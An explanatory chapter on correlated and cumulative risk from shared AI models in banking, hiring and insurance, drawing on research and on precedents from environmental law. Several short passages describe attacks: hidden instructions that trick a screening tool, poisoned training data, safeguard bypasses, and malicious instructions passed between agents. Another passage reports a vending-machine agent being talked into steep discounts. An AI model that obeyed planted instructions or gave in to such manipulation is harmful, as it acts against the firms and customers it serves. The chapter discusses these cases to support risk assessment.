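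**Who else makes the same decision about the same people?** A job applicant whom the bank rejects will probably apply to other banks nearby. If those banks use the same screening tool, they may reject that person for the same reason. The bank can ask the recruitment-software firm how many employers in the region are its customers, and whether they use the same ranking or adjust it to their own needs. The Act does not require this information in either the six-part assessment under Article 27 or the firm's instructions for use.

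The bank rated a misread CV as moderately severe because an applicant can usually find another opportunity. That rating assumes that other employers will read the CV correctly, or at least make different mistakes. The bank cannot test this assumption alone, but it can record it beside the score so that a reviewer knows to raise the severity if most employers in the region adopt similar tools.

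## Why many approved uses can fail at once

The bank's form for its screening tool records the chance that this tool will fail, but not the chance that the credit assistant or another bank's screening tool will fail in the same week. In a correlated failure, several uses fail together because they share a cause. Assessors can rate every use correctly and still miss the risk of correlated failure, because it depends on what the uses have in common.

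### Forty uses with a 1% risk each

Suppose forty uses of AI have each passed assessment with a 1% chance of serious failure in a year. They might be forty tools at one large bank, or one credit tool at each of forty banks. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. The chance of ten or more is about 6 in a trillion.

Now suppose that half of each use's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a faulty model update, that brings down all forty. The shared cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring, and each use keeps a 0.5% risk of its own. The chance of a year without any failure is then:

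0.995 × 0.995^40 = 81%

The chance of at least one failure falls to about 19%, but the chance of ten or more failures rises to about 0.5%, nearly the same as the chance of the shared cause.

| Part of each use's risk that comes from the shared cause | At least one failure in a year | Ten or more failures in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 6 in a trillion |
| A tenth | 30% | 0.1% |
| Half | 19% | 0.5% |
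| All | 1% | 1% |

In every row, each use has a 1% risk of failing each year, so the forty assessments would look the same in all four cases. The average also stays at 0.4 failures a year, but the failures cluster in fewer years, so more years have none and a bad year has far more.

A good record is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the shared cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, there is a 95% chance that it will not occur in ten years. After ten clean years, a bank could not tell whether the third row described its situation or its tools were simply better than their ratings.

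The shared cause can have this effect without affecting every use. If it had a 1% chance of occurring and then a 50% chance of making each use fail, each use's total risk would still be about 1%. But the cause would almost always make more than ten of the forty uses fail, so the chance of ten or more failures would be about 1%, twice as high as before.

### How uses come to share a cause

The simplest reason many approved uses can fail at once is that they share a model. The bank's three tools send their text to the same model, so if it misinterprets a type of document, all three can receive wrong answers that look normal. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives two examples from insurance. A shared model of buildings and land might misrepresent one construction type in several insurers' portfolios, or a language model might misclassify a threat of legal action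 as a lawsuit already filed. Each insurer would see plausible figures, and comparing them with a competitor's would not reveal the error if the competitor used the same model.

Such a fault can arrive with a model update. Many tools call a model by a general name, and the model company decides which version that name refers to. When the company switches versions, all those tools change on the same day, although their owners tested them on the old version. Withdrawing a model has a similar effect, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, because many businesses must then move to a replacement at once. Even a correct update can cause trouble, since several insurers might revise their reserves at the same moment if the new version estimates losses better.

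Uses can also share training data without sharing a model. Two companies that train on the same public text can build the same error into separate products. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested this on older and much simpler systems in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They trained models for separate tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from US census records. In one version, the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, from records of different people from the same population. They then divided the share of people whom every model got wrong by the share expected if the errors were independent. This ratio was generally higher when the models had learned from the same records, although accuracy was almost the same in both versions.

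The results for shared foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. In tests on photographs, models trained separately from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one. The method of adaptation also affected how often models failed the same people. A shared model is therefore a reason to test two uses for joint failure, but it does not establish how often they will fail the same people.

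Attacks spread through the same links. A hidden instruction that tricks the screening tool may work on every tool built on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists attacks that could reach further:

- poisoned training data that several developers use
- tricks that get past the safeguards of many different models
- malicious instructions that AI agents pass on to one another
- flaws in widely used protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to other software

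Attackers also choose their targets, so the probability of an attack on a supplier depends on how many firms it serves. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models this as a threshold. Suppose an attack on the model's supplier costs €2 million and yields €100,000 from each bank that uses the model. The attack loses money if ten banks use the model and makes a profit if more than twenty do. The fortieth bank to adopt the model thus raises the risk for the other thirty-nine, and none of their assessments reflects the increase.

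In a supplier outage, nobody can reach the model, even though it may be working perfectly. The bank's chatbot stops responding, loan officers lose their draft recommendations, and recruiters have to sort unranked applications. Everyone notices an outage, but a shared bias can continue for months before anyone compares enough decisions to see it. Outages therefore probably make up a larger share of the known cases than of the harm.

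### Dependence on a few suppliers in finance

Financial authorities already supervise dependence on a few cloud companies, and they now see the same problem in AI. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British rules for keeping financial services running through disruption, collects their positions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified the concentration of models and computing infrastructure among outside suppliers as one way AI could threaten the financial system. Parliament's Treasury Committee heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a few providers. The AI Consortium, which the Bank set up in 2025, made concentration among model providers one of its main subjects.

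A bank cannot deal with this alone. It can list its own suppliers, but it doesn't know how many competitors use the same ones, and its controls do not reduce those competitors' dependence. The UK's regime for "critical third parties" therefore lets regulators supervise certain suppliers directly. The EU has a similar regime for technology suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act.

A list of contracts can also make a sector look more varied than it is. Ten banks may buy credit software from ten vendors that all rent the same model, or from vendors with different models that run in the same data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that using a few general-purpose models across many sectors can create single points of failure. It adds that developers and regulators find it hard to see all the applications that depend on each model.

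These warnings concern exposure and do not document a case in which an AI model's failure brought down many financial firms at once. The lack of such cases makes the risk hard to price. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers might absorb a large loss from one customer but could not easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers at once. Insurers can estimate a storm's damage from its path and wind speed, but they have no such measurements for a model update that makes false statements more common on one type of question.

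### Worse decisions without a breakdown

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm works normally. Two firms can make worse hiring decisions because they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

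In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm used its own recruiters instead, it would get their first choice whenever it differed from the algorithm's.

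In an invented example of this effect, three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The calculation uses the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

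| The firm uses | The other firm uses recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If the other firm keeps its recruiters, a firm gets 6.38 with the algorithm instead of 6.21, and if the other uses the algorithm, it gets 6.18 instead of 6.14. But if both use the algorithm, each gets 6.18, which is less than the 6.21 each would get if both kept their recruiters.

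The loss here is less than 1%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best applicant first about 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, then for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm causes such a loss. They did not show that real hiring algorithms are in the range where this happens. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

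Overall welfare is a total, though, and a total can hold up while the same few people lose every time.

### The same people, rejected everywhere

The largest set of real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions. Twelve of its 16 games were the same for every applicant, and the company reused a person's results for 330 days.

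Its models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average. If each decision were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation (0.418^4). The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with 0.02% under the same rough calculation. The researchers also made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found more people rejected from all their positions than expected by chance.

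For comparison, the pymetrics study also examined an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants who failed everywhere was close to what independent decisions by the employers would produce. The two groups of jobs differ in level and location, so the contrast does not prove that the shared vendor caused the excess. But few pymetrics applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers, which suggests that the shared game results caused much of it. Employers with separate models can therefore still reject the same person repeatedly if those models use the same data.

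Applying more widely would improve an applicant's chances. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. To be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation, an applicant would have to try 25 models, compared with 10 if the models decided independently.

Those systems are older than the language models that recruiters use now. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten recent open models from ten providers. Each model chose between two invented job applicants in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other in most trials. If the models had decided independently, with even odds, this would have happened about 1% of the time.

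The exclusion rate was 5.6% with the models' raw versions and 17.3% with the finished versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions. Most of the increase had a legitimate cause. The finished models gave more weight to skills, job history and subject of study, so they agreed more often about who was better qualified. But they also favored younger applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

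An employer that tested one of these models would see a gap between age groups in its own decisions. It would not see that the other nine models mostly favour the same age groups. Because of this overlap, an applicant from a disfavoured group can lose interviews at many employers and take much longer to find a job. The experiment used short profiles and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the rates may differ for full CVs and the leading commercial models.

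### Whether another brand of model helps

Having firms use different models addresses the risk of monoculture only if those models make different mistakes. Hacker and colleagues therefore treat failures common to several models as a separate level of risk from the failure of one widely used model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, most of them now outdated. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

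Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 current models 305 multiple-choice questions and found that the models answered between 57.7% and 90.5% correctly. If 15 law firms each picked a different one of these models, most would be using a less accurate model than the best of the 15.

A simple formula shows how little a second opinion can be worth. If N estimates have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, then their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

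N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities. At that correlation, thirty estimates provide only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7. Copies of one model did even worse in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), where ten agents on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

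Using different models still makes agents somewhat less likely to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports 18,000 runs in which two AI agents handled retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. When both agents ran on the same small model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did. When one agent ran on a model from another vendor, the figure was 79%. But if the models differed, using different vendors as well made no reliable difference. A procurement rule that requires two vendors would therefore bring no reliable benefit over one that requires two models.

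Choosing models by how differently they behave works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended questions, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. The study used this method to find groups of five unusually different models. On ten other tests, a majority vote of these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from equally capable groups chosen without regard to difference. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because today's models offer so little variety.

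Some of the measured agreement may have causes other than similarity between models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an early comparison, all 37 models failed the same 160 questions, and in some cases they agreed because the test itself was flawed. Task difficulty can also produce agreement. If 40% of tasks are too hard for any small model, two unrelated small models will both fail on that 40%. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any claim of "too much" agreement depends on what one expects of independent models and on which models and questions one includes.

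When a bank wants a second model to catch the first one's errors, the reason both models make the same ones affects the remedy but not how many are missed. A different model may correct errors that come from shared training data, but if the task is too hard for all models, the bank needs a person or better information.

### When a shared model is the better choice

If forty uses don't share one good model, they may each rely on a worse one. Suppose each of forty separately built tools had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, while each use of a shared model had a 1% chance, half of it from a cause common to all forty. The separate tools would average 0.8 failures a year, and the uses of the shared model 0.4. If each failure cost €1 million however many others occurred, sharing the model would save an average of €400,000 a year.

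Sharing is cheaper unless a joint failure does much more damage than the same number of separate ones. If the yearly chance of a joint failure is 0.5%, the extra damage would have to reach €80 million to cancel the yearly saving of €400,000 (€400,000 / 0.005). A joint failure of all forty uses would then cost €120 million, three times as much as forty separate failures. A loss that much larger is implausible for tools that draft job advertisements but quite plausible for payment or credit systems, where customers of one failed bank would normally turn to another.

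A shared model also makes repairs quicker. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that when a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits, and that users share the model's development cost. Forty separate tools might each have a different defect, some of which nobody would ever find. However, the provider of a shared model cannot repair an error that goes unreported because each user mistakes it for a local problem.

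Monoculture does not always hurt applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and twenty employers, each using a model picked at random and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if employers had chosen interviewees at random. They then let each employer fill one job and each applicant accept one offer. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used one model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Monoculture also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Sending thirty applications instead of one doubled an applicant's chance of a job when all employers used one model, but multiplied it by seven when employers chose at random.

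These benefits go to people who receive offers. They do nothing for an applicant whom the shared model always ranks last.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that occur close together do not necessarily share a cause. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical problems within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of criminals.

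Chance produces more clusters of failures than most people expect. If large organisations had an average of one widely reported outage a week, and the outages were independent, there would still be about a 17% chance of at least one week in a year with five or more. News coverage adds to the impression of clustering, because after three failures, reporters and readers notice a fourth that they would otherwise have ignored.

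There may be an indirect connection. AI tools are finding many new software flaws, and organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers can exploit them. Rushed patches can cause new faults. But many IT departments face this pressure, and neither a single repair nor a change of AI supplier would remove it.

If a bank's chatbot and credit assistant fail on the same morning, the timing alone does not show that the failures share a cause. Staff should also check whether both tools called the same model version, whether tools on other models kept working, and whether the fault disappears when they restore the earlier version. Failures months apart can also share a cause. The same bias may surface in March through a complaint about a loan and in September through a rejected job application, and two departments that log these as separate incidents will not find the common cause unless the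 records name the model.

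## Harm that builds up across firms and sectors

Cumulative harm can occur even when every tool works as its owner approved, because effects that are small in each use can become serious in total across many uses, firms or years. In a correlated failure, by contrast, several tools go wrong at once.

### Five hundred correct assessments

Suppose a lender rates a use of AI as serious if it wrongly affects at least 1,000 people a year. Its credit tool wrongly turns down 200 creditworthy borrowers a year, so the lender rates the tool as minor. If 500 lenders have the same rule and the same result, the total is:

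500 × 200 = 100,000 wrongful refusals a year

This is a hundred times the threshold, although every lender applied its own rule correctly.

A tool's rating depends on how many firms share the market. If 500 lenders use the same tool and each decides 10,000 applications a year, a 2% error rate means 200 wrongful refusals per lender. A single company making all those decisions would count 100,000 and rate the same tool as serious. The error rate is 2% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many people are affected.

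The 500 tools' 100,000 refusals could fall on 100,000 people once each or on the same 10,000 people ten times each, and each lender's file would look the same in both cases. Repeated rejection of the same people can happen in hiring.

### Why the total is missing from the file

Each lender sees only its own uses and enters only its own 10,000 applicants in the form's field for the number of people affected. A model provider sees traffic from many customers but can't tell which loan refusals were wrong. Even if the lenders pooled their figures, the total might mean little, because one may count borrowers who later proved creditworthy and another only the complaints it upheld. *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (Nelson, 2025) describes the same difficulty with pollution and water use, where public agencies collect data in incompatible forms, companies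 treat theirs as trade secrets, and there may be no institution with a mandate to combine the data.

The lender also gains little from preventing the harm, because most of it falls on borrowers. Suppose the lender could cut wrongful refusals from 200 to 50 a year by spending €150,000 on better data about irregular incomes. Each wrongful refusal costs the lender €300 in lost profit and the borrower €3,000, for instance because the borrower needed a car for a job.

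- Gain for the lender: 150 × €300 = €45,000
- Gain for lender and borrowers together: 150 × €3,300 = €495,000

In its file, the lender would probably describe the better data as "disproportionate to the risk", although the benefit is more than three times the cost. An auditor can check whose losses the calculation includes.

The effects can also move into another sector. A borrower who is refused a car loan may turn down a job across town. A year later, an employer's screening tool marks the borrower down for a gap in employment, and a landlord's software rejects the borrower for a low income. Both programs may have read their data correctly. Neither the lender's file nor the employer's shows that the loan refusal led to the gap. A financial supervisor would review the lender's file and another authority the employer's, while Annex III does not list tenant screening by private landlords.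 An assessment may miss these effects if its section on consequences stops at the tool's own decision.

Lenders have no agreed baseline either. If the rate of wrongful refusals rose by 0.2 percentage points a year, each annual review might record "no material change", yet after ten years the rate would have doubled from 2% to 4%. Nelson calls the general problem "shifting baseline syndrome", in which people forget earlier conditions, or never knew them, and so tolerate gradual decline. Researchers have observed it among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania. A lender can guard against it by including in every review both the first year's rate and the rate before the lender used AI.

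The choice of time period alone can change the rating. If a wrongful refusal makes credit more expensive for five years, 200 new cases a year mean about 1,000 people are living with the effects at any one time. The tool then reaches the lender's threshold with the same number of errors. If a file gives "people affected" without a period, the figure could mean either new cases per year or everyone living with the effects at one time.

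It is also hard to determine how much of the harm each firm caused. If ten lenders wrongly refuse the same borrower, any one of them could have prevented the harm, and each can blame the other nine. In its file, a firm tends to make this argument by writing that customers can apply elsewhere.

Under the OECD guidance on responsible AI, a company contributes to harm if its activities cause the harm in combination with those of others. The contribution must be substantial, which excludes "minor or trivial contributions". Suppose 500 lenders each wrongly refuse 200 applicants. The better reading is that each lender caused its own 200 refusals outright. If each were instead treated as a contributor to the total of 100,000, its 0.2% share could be dismissed as trivial, and no lender would count as having contributed. This reading does not work for harm that cannot be divided into cases, such as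 a falling water table near data centres that serve thousands of firms, or public distrust of written advice after years of chatbot errors.

### Four levels at which the harm can arise

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels of system-wide risk from AI. The table lists their examples, and the last column adds an entry that would connect the assessment of a single use to each level.

| Level | Example | Useful entry in the file |
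|---|---|---|
| Single model | A widely used language model carries the same bias into hiring, lending and content moderation | The model and its version |
| Several models | Institutions whose models learned from similar data react alike and amplify market swings | What the model has in common with competitors' models |
| Model and platform | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X | Where the output can spread, and how fast |
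| Model and institution | Predictive policing software builds old biases into decisions about where to send officers | Whether today's decisions become tomorrow's data |

The levels can overlap, since a police force might use software built on a popular language model. The fourth level is where harm can most easily grow without any new error. If officers patrol one district more heavily, they record more offences there, and the software is then more likely to send them back.

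Hacker and colleagues also distinguish the sum of individual harms from collective harm, which exceeds that sum. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with child murder. The harm to him was grave, but they would not call it a system-wide risk if such cases remained rare. If false statements became so common that people stopped trusting evidence in court, everyone who relies on courts would be harmed, including people no chatbot had made false statements about. Multiplying 500 lenders by 200 refusals counts only the individual harms, so it gives a lower limit for the total harm.

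### When different firms' agents react to each other

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Agents that belong to different firms can do harm together even if each follows a sensible rule.

Suppose an energy company's agent sets customers' deposits and a bank's agent sets their credit limits, and each agent can see the other's latest figure through a credit bureau. For every €100 added to a deposit, the bank's agent cuts the credit limit by €80. For every €100 cut from the limit, the energy company's agent adds €75 to the deposit. A customer then pays one bill late, and the deposit rises by €100. The limit falls by €80, so the deposit rises by another €60, so the limit falls by another €48. The steps get smaller, and the deposit rises in total by:

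€100 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = €250

A firm that tested its agent alone would see one modest reaction, but together the agents multiply the first increase by two and a half. If the product of the two reaction rates were 1 or more, the increases would not level off on their own.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty falls to a clearly defined party. None of these assumptions holds for the customer's deposit. The result depends on an agent outside the system, it changes whenever the other firm adjusts its agent, and neither firm alone produced it. Gardhouse and colleagues call such fragmented responsibility the "many hands problem" and doubt that requiring providers to disclose information can solve it.

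Evidence of harm from interactions between firms' agents is still limited. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with trials in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Employees talked the agent into steep discounts, and an improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Another company's agent might exploit such weaknesses and could repeat a successful trick thousands of times. The trials did not test this, because the customers were people.

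### Slow accumulation and sudden catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) extends the idea of cumulative harm to existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the action of an AI system far more capable than people. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, which many researchers treat as social risks separate from existential ones, would then contribute to existential risk.

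Damage need not build up, even over a long series of disruptions, if courts, markets and newsrooms repair it faster than new damage arrives. Kasirzadeh does not estimate the critical thresholds, so an assessor cannot use the accumulative hypothesis to determine how close a society is to one.

Cumulative harm matters even if the accumulative hypothesis is wrong, because 100,000 wrongful refusals a year are serious even in a society that is not close to collapse. The distinction between decisive and accumulative paths is still useful for checking an assessment's scope, since an assessor who looks only for a single large incident leaves out the accumulative path.

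### Assessing a whole sector

BSR, a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has assessed the human rights effects of the whole software-as-a-service sector, meaning companies that supply software to businesses online. The assessment covers five areas: customers' use of the software, privacy, responsible AI, content, and the design of tools that affect workers. For each, it lists company-level and cumulative impacts separately.

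One company-level example under responsible AI is a bank that discriminates because its software learned from historical data. The matching cumulative impact is that biased models across business and government may deepen existing inequality. BSR also warns that widespread use of unexplained AI may make it seem normal. A company's own assessment would hardly show that effect, since one firm can seldom change what a society regards as normal.

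The sector's uses were too varied to list, so BSR used three hypothetical providers to describe how severity would differ by type of service. BSR gives no number of people affected, trend or threshold for the cumulative impacts under responsible AI. A firm can use them to see what its own assessment form leaves out, but not to tell whether the harm is growing.

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) follows the technology from data suppliers to users. Keeping a chatbot from producing hate speech, for example, may require cleaner training data, further training of the model and better filters in the product, and a different company may control each of these. If several companies must cooperate on a remedy, BSR wants one of them to be the single point of contact, so that they cannot send the victim from one to the next. This helps more with companies that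 supply one another than with 500 lenders that have no dealings with each other.

### The precedent in environmental law

Environmental regulators have dealt with cumulative harm for decades, because one farm's ammonia seldom ruins a habitat on its own. Cumulative-effects assessment therefore starts from what needs protection, such as a river or a species, and adds up everything that affects it. Nelson argues that the law must clearly define what to protect and in what condition, ensure that information is shared, provide for intervention to keep the total within limits, and coordinate the bodies involved. How much harm a given total does depends on its context. A volume of water that is negligible in a large river can be catastrophic in a small stream, and 200 wrongful refusals do more damage in a town with two lenders than in a city with fifty.

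Dutch and German nitrogen rules show how much the cut-off for ignoring a project's contribution matters. Both countries use critical loads, the amounts of nitrogen above which a habitat is at risk. *Atmospheric nitrogen deposition and exceedance of critical loads* (Bleeker, Geupel and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems. For habitats in the EU's Natura 2000 network of protected sites, Germany mainly uses a cut-off of 0.3 kilograms per hectare a year, or about 21 moles. The Dutch cut-off is 0.01 moles, less than a two-thousandth of that, though the Dutch calculation stops 25 kilometres from the source. Forty German projects that each added 0.25 kilograms would add 10 kilograms in total, yet each would fall below the cut-off. The Dutch rule would count all forty, but it also requires calculations for very small sources.

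For ecosystems outside the network, a larger German installation can qualify for approval in three ways:

1. Its own load is no more than 5 kilograms per hectare a year.
2. Its load and the existing background load together stay below the limit for that ecosystem.
3. Its own load is no more than 30% of that limit.

The second test is cumulative, and applicants can apply it because the German Environment Agency publishes the background load for every square kilometre. A lender has no comparable data on the wrongful refusals that people in a region have already faced. The third test weakens the second because it allows a project even where the total exceeds the limit.

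Assessors must also decide which other projects to count. A German court had left out projects whose applications came later than that of the project under review but were approved first. The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release no. 38/2019 of 15 May 2019* reports that this breached EU law, and that an assessment must as a rule include every project already approved. An AI assessment that followed this rule would need updating as competitors adopted similar tools.

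In 2015 the Netherlands launched a national programme that assessed the total nitrogen from all firms together. It was meant to reduce nitrogen in protected areas while leaving room for economic growth, and authorities relied on it to grant permits. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* summarises a November 2018 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU on farming near sites that were already above their critical loads. According to Stibbe's *The impact of the Division’s PAN decision*, the court accepted such programmes in principle, but only if a scientifically sound assessment shows beyond reasonable doubt that they will not harm protected nature. In 2019 the Dutch Council of State ruled that authorities could no longer base permits on the programme. A sector-wide assessment can spare individual firms some work, but if it fails, every approval that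 relies on it is in doubt.

The American record is mixed too. *Cumulative Effects as a Decision‑Forcing Analysis* examines six contested federal projects between 1962 and 2025. Their direct effects were similar to those of projects the government had approved. In five cases, cumulative analysis was the basis for refusing, cancelling or substantially limiting the project. Nobody carried out such an analysis for the sixth, and the damage spread across a whole river basin and later required extremely costly restoration. Because the study chose cases in which cumulative effects far exceeded direct ones, it shows what the method can achieve but not what it usually achieves.

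Routine practice looks weaker. *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues, 2026) reviewed analyses by the federal Bureau of Land Management in Alaska and Colorado. Staff frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely gave the methods, scope or citations that policy recommends. These details appeared more often in the broader regional analyses that the site-specific ones relied on. People completing an AI assessment form with a box for "wider effects" could easily do the same, filling in the box without giving a reviewer anything to check.

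Courts and governments can also narrow the assessment of cumulative harm. Paterson argues in *After Cumulative Effects* (2026) that the US Supreme Court's 2025 *Seven County* decision changed the test from whether an effect is foreseeable to whether it falls within the agency's jurisdiction. A similar test for AI would exclude the harm that passes from a lender to an employer. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a framework for cumulative impacts in November 2024, but *Unfinished Business* (2026), a review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, reports that changes since January 2025 have undermined the agency's ability to use it.

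### Whose task it is

One can object that cumulative harm is a task for governments. Only a public authority can require figures from all 500 lenders and set a limit that binds them all. A lender that acts alone pays the full cost while 499 others carry on as before. How much total harm to accept is also a political choice, and a bank's risk committee has no mandate to make it. Dutch law sets such a limit for nitrogen by requiring at least half of the sensitive habitat area in protected sites to be below its critical load by 2030. When progress fell short, Greenpeace sued the state rather than individual farms, and a court ordered the government to cut the pollution, as Frost (2025) reports in *Dutch government ordered to cut nitrogen emissions by 2030*.

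The reply is that firms hold the data. Only a lender can find out how its tool treated its own applicants, and an authority cannot add up wrongful refusals that no lender has counted. BSR also says that the companies closest to a use may be best placed to recognise its risks, but that many are small and lack the skills or resources. Companies do not have to wait for a public limit either. IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, offers them a six-step process in its *Good Practice Handbook on Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013). Clinton-era guidance for US agencies does not accept missing research as a reason to skip the analysis.

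Competition law complicates the response, because lenders that exchange details of their credit decisions could end up coordinating them. According to the OECD, joint initiatives on responsible conduct typically do not break competition law. It suggests that companies work openly, include the initiative in their existing compliance programmes and consult the competition authority when in doubt. Lenders could also send their figures to a supervisor or an independent body that publishes only totals.

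The two positions are compatible, as the German nitrogen rules show. The applicant calculates its own load, and the state supplies the background figure and the limit. People who see cumulative harm as a public task can still properly expect a lender to count its wrongful refusals by a common definition, report them, and respect a limit once there is one. Those who place more responsibility on firms can go further and expect it to:

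- ask its software supplier how many competitors use the same tool, and record a refusal to answer
- follow up a sample of rejected applicants to learn whether they found credit elsewhere
- keep its first-year figures in every later review
- take part in a sector-wide study if one exists

Neither side can reasonably expect one lender to estimate the national total or to compensate people whom the other 499 turned away. If each of the 500 lenders reports its 200 cases, the authority can calculate the total of 100,000. It would have to match individuals across lenders to find out whether these are 100,000 people or 10,000 people refused ten times each. Matching requires personal data and a legal basis for combining it, which a public body is much more likely to obtain than a group of competing lenders.

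## Combining risk across a firm's use cases

A lender can combine the risks of its own uses of AI because it holds the files on all of them, though it cannot add up its competitors' wrongful refusals. It has to list the uses, record what each one depends on, group those that could fail together and choose a rule for calculating the total risk. It can then test scenarios that affect several uses at once, set limits and report to the board. The choice of rule needs the most thought, because two reasonable rules can give a board opposite impressions of the same uses.

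### Building the AI register

The AI Act does not require deployers to keep an internal register of all their uses, but few large firms could work out their duties without one. Suppose the bank now has six uses. It rates each use's likelihood and severity of failure from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two, for a score of up to 25. It also estimates how much one serious failure of each use would cost the bank. The figures are invented.

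| Use | Model | Supplier the bank pays | Main data | People affected | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting job advertisements | Model B | Office-software firm | Job descriptions | Applicants | 4 | €0.5m |
| Chatbot | Model A | Model company | Account details | Customers | 6 | €1m |
| Screening tool | Model A | Recruitment-software firm | CVs | Applicants | 6 | €1m |
| Document reader for loan papers | Model A | Model company | Payslips, tax forms | Borrowers | 8 | €2m |
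| Credit assistant | Model A | Model company | Income figures, transactions | Borrowers | 9 | €3m |
| Fraud detection | The bank's own | None | Transactions | Customers | 12 | €5m |

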